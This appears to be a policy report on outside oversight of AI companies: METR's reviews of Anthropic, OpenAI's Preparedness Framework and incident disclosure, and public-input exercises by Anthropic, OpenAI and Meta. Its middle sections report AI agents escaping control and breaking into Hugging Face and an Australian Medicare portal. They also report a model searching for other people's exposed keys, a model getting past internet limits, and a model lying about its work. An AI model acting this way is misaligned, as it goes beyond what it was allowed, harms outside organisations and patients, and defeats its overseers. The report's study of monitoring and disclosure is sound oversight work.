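METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The review published on 8 May 2026 best shows what such work can achieve, because METR recorded both its criticisms and its dealings with the company. It covered one section of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

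Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent.

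Five of the sixteen initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them individually and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered the company's summary inaccurate. It also thought the survey's wording, including a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see", might have encouraged staff to understate what the model could do.

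Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR also raised a more basic objection, that progress could speed up dangerously before that point, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research during months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone (METR, 2026).

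METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. On 27 April it sent the company two versions of its review. One assessed the report as it stood. In the other, METR assumed the expected revisions, including a correct description of the unanswered question, and dropped one significant criticism and one minor one as a result. METR also recommended a larger survey, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 per cent, none of which Anthropic had to accept. Opus 4.6 stayed in public use, consistent with METR's conclusion.

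Even so, a member of the public could not have done this review, because METR saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, neither of which was public. It also discussed them with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it made no redactions. METR wrote that it wanted later agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

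### Evaluators inside the company

METR obtained those terms in the autumn. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI progress and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies as a first step. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions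 in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after this review.

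Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outside observer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a public authority that the bank does not choose and that can restrict the bank's business. Anthropic chose METR, which can publish its findings but cannot order the company to do anything. Experts told Reuters that Anthropic's power to choose its evaluators casts doubt on their independence.

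Access also varies within a single report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new terms, so it could still have vetoed the result. Their colleagues at METR, who reviewed the section on automated research, had extensive private data and interviews with staff.

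In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), those colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, though they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to move faster, which would make the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said this assessment was separate from the embedded scheme, so it does not show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction rights there.

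McCandlish's argument is plausible and is a reason to have someone outside the company see the evidence. Everyone else has to trust METR's summary. According to thezvi, that summary led many readers to expect faster progress, so outside review can evidently inform public debate even when most of the supporting evidence stays private.

### Who decides whether the benefits are worth it

In each Risk Report, Anthropic explains whether it believes the risks of its models are justified by "corresponding benefits to the world". The answer depends on how people weigh those risks and benefits, as well as on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who needs a new drug for a disease might accept a slightly higher chance of a pandemic to get it, while someone in a crowded city with few hospital beds might not.

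Anthropic's specialists and executives make this judgement. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. All these people face the same risk from a pandemic as everyone else, but the public did not choose them, and Anthropic's executives stand to gain from the company's success in a way that most people do not.

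External reviewers do little to fill this gap. Anthropic asks them whether they disagree with any key claim, so they could dispute one about benefits, but it selects them for their knowledge of dangerous capabilities. METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio is assigned the weapons chapter. None of these assignments includes the section on benefits.

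That section may be the one that most needs an outsider's view. Its heading is "Benefits from Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company". Where competitors' behaviour is important to the company's case, Anthropic is also to consider its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. People who trust Anthropic more than its rivals might accept its presence at the frontier as a benefit to the world, but others would give that benefit little weight against even a small chance of disaster.

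The same difficulty affects the thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model used to meet it by being able to give threat actors significant help, but now it must be able to replace experts who are hard to find. Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report that its models might give such actors significant help without meeting the new threshold, according to The Next Web. The company said it made the change because the new wording better tracks the threat. Specialists may well agree, but the change also raised the amount of help a model can give before Anthropic's own plan calls for wider protections, and the company did not have to ask anyone outside whether that was acceptable.

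Anthropic has a case for limiting the policy to catastrophic risk, since it handles other harms through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Its Collective Constitutional AI exercise also asked members of the public what rules its models should follow, but not how much catastrophic risk to accept. Voluntary policies can also have effects beyond the company that writes them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits frameworks of this kind with serving as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, where elected legislators made the final decisions.

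Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. It does not claim that its own executives are the right people to make these decisions permanently. It mentions national regulation as one possible form of third-party governance, and standards bodies and auditors as a shorter-term substitute. Unlike auditors whom the developers choose and pay, a regulator that answers to a legislature would give voters an indirect say in how much risk is acceptable.

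## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the outsiders affected by its 2026 incidents

Anthropic must obtain an external review in some narrow circumstances, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes outside testing and expert advice on releases optional. In 2026, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models, and an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Neither organisation had a say in OpenAI's work. NIST wrote its provisions on complaints and incidents for people in this position, so the two cases are a fair test of whether a frontier company does what NIST describes.

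### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger, so it also needs safeguards during development.

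An internal Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company reviews the test results and proposed safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's chair and members and can decide without consulting them.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions, and it can review them and demand reports. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company, and its board can reverse a decision "where necessary", though OpenAI does not say when that would be. The directors can therefore overrule Altman, but the public does not elect them, and the framework gives outsiders no way to put a case to them.

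OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an 18 November post about the company's practices since the summer, describes a similar structure. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That sounds weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every covered release, although OpenAI may only mean that smaller decisions do not reach the group.

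### Where outsiders come in

The framework provides for outsiders at eight main points.

| Point of entry | Who takes part | Duty or option |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks to track | Academics, independent experts, industry bodies, the US government | Option, "where appropriate" |
| Studying risks that OpenAI does not yet formally track | External experts | Duty, with no detail on whom or how often |
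| Testing a model's capabilities | Third-party evaluators | Option, if OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible |
| Stress-testing safeguards | Third-party testers | Option, if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and good testers are available |
| Advising the Safety Advisory Group | Independent experts | Option, which the group "may" take up |
| Checking security for models at High | Third-party auditors | Duty, "regularly" |
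| Reporting security flaws | Good-faith researchers | Duty to encourage reports through bug bounties |
| Reading test results and the reasons for a major release | Anyone | Duty to publish, with redactions |

Most of the duties concern security and publication. A security auditor can tell OpenAI whether a thief could copy a model's weights, but does not judge whether the model is too dangerous to release, which OpenAI can decide without asking anyone outside the company.

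This flexibility has some justification, because OpenAI releases models often, many of them are small updates, and few organisations can competently test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If outside testing were always required, a company might have to hire poor testers or delay a harmless release. But the people who want to release a model also decide whether it needs outside review. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can at least request a review that the executives did not want.

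OpenAI does use its options for getting outside feedback. In August 2026 it said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the cyber capabilities of its next model, Astra, before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In December 2025 OpenAI had also announced a Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025) described in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders who would work closely with the company's teams.

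Cyber defenders come closer to representing affected people than most experts do, because some of them protect the hospitals and utilities that attackers would target. But OpenAI wanted them for their experience, and an advisory group cannot stop a release. OpenAI has asked the public for views on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but the Preparedness Framework does not include a similar public consultation on severe risk.

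OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European rules, is slightly more open to outsiders. OpenAI wrote that the NIST AI RMF had informed its approach. Under the framework, the company "may solicit" input from external experts "and other stakeholders" when it assesses risks or safeguards. A water utility could count as a stakeholder, but OpenAI would not have to consult it. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

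### The rewrite announced in August

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document, much of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI told reporters that the tighter rules were part of a wider change and not solely a response to the break-in, according to The Free Press Journal.

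In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It also promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls to match. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing it two days later. It seems not to have published an updated framework by then, or by the start of December. The company had introduced stricter controls in the meantime, but the 2025 version contains no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check the decision to release.

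OpenAI has published parts of its new thinking separately, including early guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September. Safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power use, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI also said it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but did not make clear whether this would be the new Preparedness Framework. By 18 November it was describing safety cases as part of its own process.

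The September post also contains the only invitation to outsiders that seems to bear on the new rules. OpenAI said it was sharing the guidelines to make its thinking transparent and to "invite feedback from the community", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover training but not deployment, the stage most people encounter. Other AI researchers are best able to respond. Someone who runs a hospital network is unlikely to have views on how to grade a reinforcement learning task, though they may have strong views on how soon OpenAI should report an intrusion.

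OpenAI does not appear to have held a formal consultation on the framework, and it is not known whether the Frontier Risk Council advised on it. The 2025 version does not call for a consultation. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and Altman or his designee decides whether to adopt them. The public could read NIST's drafts but may not see OpenAI's new text until it is final, even though the framework governs the release of models used around the world.

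Around the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and argued that society should set them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI prefers to base the limits on a measure of how well a model predicts text. To set a limit, society would need to be able to check values of this measure, but OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

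### Two break-ins

NIST expects organisations to give affected communities a way to report problems (Measure 3.3) and to tell them about incidents (Manage 4.3). OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers the first better than the second. It lists support tickets, external reporting forms, regulators and the press among the ways OpenAI may learn of an incident, which staff then assess and investigate. Afterwards, the company considers whether the law requires a report to the authorities and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". OpenAI can therefore decide case by case whether to tell the people affected.

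The table lists the events within weeks of that document's publication. OpenAI gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack and its own discovery in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | June |
| Who made the first known discovery | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI, in August |
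| OpenAI linked it to its own agents | 20 July | August |
| Whom OpenAI told, and when | The public, within days | The Australian government, on 10 September |
| From access to OpenAI's discovery | About a week | One to three months |
| From OpenAI's discovery to notice | Days | Between 10 and 40 days |
| Later account | Technical report, 26 August | Admission on 6 October that its response was "not good enough" |

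Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The agents had reached a limited set of data and several accounts, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. From 16 July, Hugging Face users could change their passwords and check the models they had published for tampering. The warning came from Hugging Face because OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

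A reporting form would have been of limited use to Hugging Face at first, because it did not know whose agents had attacked it. The water utility in the earlier example knew whom to write to because it had traced the failed logins to the AI company's servers. A victim that cannot identify the developer has to announce the attack publicly and hope that the right company recognises its own agents. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI made the connection, though it is unclear how much the announcement helped OpenAI do so.

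The Medicare case is worse for OpenAI. An agent opened files that were not meant for the public, and the portal's operators apparently did not know. They therefore could not complain through the channel described in NIST's Measure 3.3. They depended entirely on the notice described in Manage 4.3, which came at least ten weeks after the agent opened the files. Until then, they could not use OpenAI's knowledge to identify the files or close the gap.

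If any of the files contained details about patients or doctors, those members of the public could have watched for misuse of their information, but only after OpenAI had told the government and the government had checked the files and contacted them. Any delay in telling the government would also have delayed when these people found out.

Hugging Face and the Australian government are also better placed than most victims, because both can employ security staff and get a reply from OpenAI's executives. If an agent opened a small clinic's records, the clinic would be less likely to notice, and a journalist would be less likely to ask OpenAI about it.

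Neither incident came near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company can closely follow a policy on catastrophic harm and still have no established procedure for telling a health service that an AI agent has accessed its files.

### What changed afterwards

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six cases in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company said it was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard. Any employee can now flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation.

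The third track is for larger investigations and has no comparable deadline. OpenAI expects it to apply mainly to complex cases involving third parties. The public could therefore learn within two weeks that a model had lied about its work inside OpenAI, but wait much longer to learn that an agent had entered someone else's system. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Employees who want a case disclosed can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them, but outsiders cannot appeal.

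The Medicare intrusion was not among the six cases, although OpenAI had told the Australian government about it six days earlier. The omission does not prove that OpenAI was hiding the incident, since the government may have needed time to secure the portal. But the new framework did little for the outsiders affected by that intrusion.

Several of the six cases also involved outsiders. In one, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user, in October and again in January. In another, a model searched public code for access keys that other people had exposed by mistake. A general report on OpenAI's website tells the owner of such a key little, because she needs to know which key to replace.

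OpenAI responded quickly to a later incident. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI reported this by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days. This case was easier than the Medicare one because OpenAI's monitoring caught it within minutes and the staff investigating it did not have to reconstruct events from months earlier.

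The guidelines of 28 September should help with older cases. OpenAI recommends that developers store records of what agents do that nobody, including the agents, can alter later. With reliable records, a company could tell a victim sooner which files an agent opened, and would have less reason to wait until it was sure.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups to examine its models. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will study, among other things, whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the groups will see some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data. The article doesn't mention any assignment to check whether OpenAI promptly notifies the organisations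 its agents reach.

The terms also fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thought the company was hiding an incident might therefore reasonably keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

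Apollo has some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can say when redactions weaken its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

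In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That figure is an allegation, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. If it is roughly right, OpenAI has had to decide whom to tell about many more incidents than those that made the news.

### Would earlier and wider notice have helped?

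To test how early it could have known about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. With a day's warning, Hugging Face could have put more staff on watch and restricted access to its most sensitive systems.

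The replay mainly supports the case for better monitoring. It is weaker evidence for notice than it seems, because OpenAI ran it itself, after the event, on an attack it already understood. At the time of the alert, staff might not have known where the agents were heading, and the sensible response would have been to shut them down.

The argument for notice after an intrusion is stronger. After an agent has entered a system, the owner needs to know which records it opened, whether it changed anything and whether it could return. The developer has some of this information in its logs and the owner has the rest, so neither can judge the damage alone, just as the AI company in the earlier example could not know what an intruder might do at the pumping station.

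Telling more people about an incident can also help those it did not affect. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal. The order of events does not prove that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, but a company that learns a competitor's agents broke out during testing has an obvious reason to check its own records, and other platforms have a reason to check for similar intrusions.

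OpenAI gives security, legal obligations and responsible disclosure as reasons for delay. Responsible disclosure is the practice of letting the owner of a flawed system fix it before anyone publishes the flaw. If OpenAI had announced in August that an agent could open private files on a government health portal, criminals might have tried the same thing before the portal's staff could respond. This is a good reason to delay a public announcement, and also to tell the portal's operators immediately so they can fix the flaw.

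Uncertainty is a more serious difficulty. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A company that sent warnings based on such results could alarm organisations its agents had never touched, and after several false alarms a busy security team might ignore a real warning.

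But a first notice can be short. OpenAI could tell a system's owner that one of its agents appears to have opened certain files on a certain date, that the investigation is continuing, and whom to call. The owner could then check its own logs and might find out what happened faster than OpenAI could alone. A mistaken warning would take up some hours of the owner's time, whereas delaying a correct one could leave people's private information exposed for weeks without their knowledge.

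The reasons for delay justify withholding technical details from the public for a time, and waiting to tell individual patients until someone knows whose records are involved, but they hardly justify taking at least ten days, and perhaps as many as forty, to tell a government about its own portal. OpenAI's admission of 6 October suggests it came to a similar view.

NIST's Manage 4.3 sets no deadline, so a company that told an affected clinic a year later could claim to have communicated the incident. OpenAI has proposed international standards with common severity levels and thresholds for reporting incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Such standards would help governments compare cases. The operators of the next affected portal would benefit more from a separate and much shorter deadline for private notice, counted from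 the day the developer has good reason to think that its agent has been inside their system.

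## Public-input exercises on how models should behave

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked ordinary people how their chatbots should behave, though Anthropic and OpenAI give the public no part in their decisions about catastrophic risk. Some of these exercises involved more than a thousand people. In each, the company set the question and decided what to do with the answers.

### Rules for a chatbot, chosen by vote

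Anthropic trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's staff compiled the list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to steer technology, ran an experiment in which Americans wrote a constitution instead.

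For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because the survey company did not track that. They accepted only people who had read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since a pilot without this filter had attracted too many junk answers. The filter was practical, but it excluded people who take no interest in AI and may still feel its effects.

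Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The researchers seeded it with 21 statements, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Because they did not discuss the statements with one another, the exercise was large-scale consultation rather than deliberation.

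The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, abusive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They treated a statement as irrelevant if a new constitution could not put it into effect. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

To choose among the remaining statements, they calculated a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, A and B, with A nearly twice the size of B. For each statement *s*, the researchers multiplied the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree:

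GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

They kept the highest-scoring statements, which in practice meant those above 0.723. A statement that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other supported would score 0.72, just too low to be included, even though more than 80 per cent of all participants agreed with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because either group could block a statement that most participants liked. Smaller minorities had no such protection. A statement that nine in ten members of each group supported would score 0.81 and pass, even if all its opponents belonged to the same small religious community.

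The researchers also based the length of the public constitution on Anthropic's own. Anthropic's contained 95 distinct ideas, so they stopped when the public list had 95. They reasoned that training was more likely to work if the two documents had similar length and density. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model, changing as little as they could.

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, on presenting all sides of a question and on making AI accessible to disabled people. There was little polarisation, with the shares of votes for and against the median statement differing by 75 percentage points. However, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree a chatbot should be fair might still disagree about what fairness requires in a particular conversation.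 The researchers also left the model to work out what to do when two principles conflicted.

### What the public's rules did to the model

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two scored within half a percentage point of each other on general knowledge and school mathematics. The model with the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. People who compared the models found them about equally helpful but rated the one with Anthropic's rules slightly more harmless, by a barely statistically significant margin.

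Some answers also differed in ways one would expect from the rules. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with the public's rules explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On questions from American opinion polls, however, answers from the public's model were 2 to 3 points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this model declined to give its opinion more often because participants had asked for impartiality.

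Participants were told in the instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They decided most of what went into an experimental model, though the researchers chose the scoring method and the cut-off. Anthropic used little of their input in the models it offered to customers. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

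### OpenAI's grants and the survey that followed

OpenAI began in May 2023 by announcing grants for teams to design democratic ways of deciding the rules that AI systems follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance gave ten of them $100,000 each.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found people often changed their views, sometimes from one day to the next. A single survey may therefore soon be out of date. Some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. However, every session included a few people who objected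 to stopping an AI assistant from answering certain questions at all, and a majority vote overruled them.

In January 2024 OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. The Star's *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024) reported that the team had two members at the time. Perrigo's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (2024) reported that Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, was advising OpenAI on how to find public consensus on AI rules.

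In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people with its rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec. Participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. They did not read the Spec itself, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). Each person was given between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

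OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences. Its rankings might therefore have partly reflected what people like, not only what the Spec requires, which would raise the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings and that another model might have interpreted the Spec differently.

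### What OpenAI accepted and what it refused

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in them, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether the changes brought the rankings closer to participants' choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI expects the researcher-led method to work less well as the number of participants grows, because a researcher cannot read a million people's reasons.

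OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, accepting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OwnYourAI, a technology vendor, gives three examples in its summary, *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | Reworded the rule | The permission applies whatever the politician, party or campaign |
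| Political content tailored to particular people, which many participants favoured | Did not adopt it | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults, which a large share supported | Postponed it | Already fitted OpenAI's intentions, but needed more research and safeguards |

The decision on tailored political content is easy to defend because a participant who saw one helpful letter to one voter had no reason to imagine a campaign sending a different letter to each of ten million voters. OpenAI similarly notes that its survey recorded individual preferences about specific prompts and did not ask people to consider wider social effects.

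But the company could have described that danger to participants and asked again. It did not show them its final proposals, even to check that it had understood what participants meant. Their position was much like that of the mothers in Arnstein's playground surveys.

Before the survey, pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some of the changes described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025). In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that public feedback had led to many changes since the first version and that it was still investing in collective alignment. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, but a group from different parts of the company approves the final text, so outsiders can influence the decision but have no vote.

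### Meta's forums

Meta's exercises come closest to deliberation. The company has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, on the three events listed in *Community forums*.

| Date | Participants | Where | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 6,488 | 32 countries | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's virtual worlds |
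| October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Principles for how generative AI deals with users |
| October 2024 | 887 | India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | How AI agents should personalise their help and interact with users |

The lab uses deliberative polling, in which researchers survey a sample of people, have them discuss proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and then survey them again. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a 2023 poll in which participants met by video in 166 software-moderated groups of about ten. They considered questions such as whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations, seem human, or take part in a romantic relationship. Each country had a control group that did not deliberate, so the researchers could separate the effect of the discussions from that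 of the month's news.

The share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose slightly, from 49.8 per cent before the forum to 54.4 per cent afterwards, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. That is a net change of about 18 people. Across the four countries, the views of people who used AI and people who did not became more alike.

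Meta profits when people think better of AI, so a sceptic might ask whether the forum informed participants or persuaded them. The experts disagreed with each other, which gives some protection against one-sided persuasion. The control groups help less, because they can show that a forum changed people's minds but not whether different briefing materials would have changed them in the opposite direction.

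It is harder to trace what Meta did with the answers. According to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), the exercise was meant to complement what the company hears from experts, academics and other stakeholders when it develops policy. Meta could meet that aim whether it adopted every proposal or none. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* sets a higher standard, that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss it and understand why it was adopted. OpenAI's survey gave participants much less chance for discussion, but the company at least published its reasons for rejecting some of their preferences.

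### Obstacles inside the companies

The staff who run such exercises often have little influence over the products. *Going public* (Groves, 2023), a study for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on 12 interviews. Nine were with people who planned or followed up public participation work at commercial AI labs, and three with outside experts on participation. An earlier version appeared at a conference in June 2023, so the interviews took place before that autumn's exercises and before OpenAI had a Collective Alignment team.

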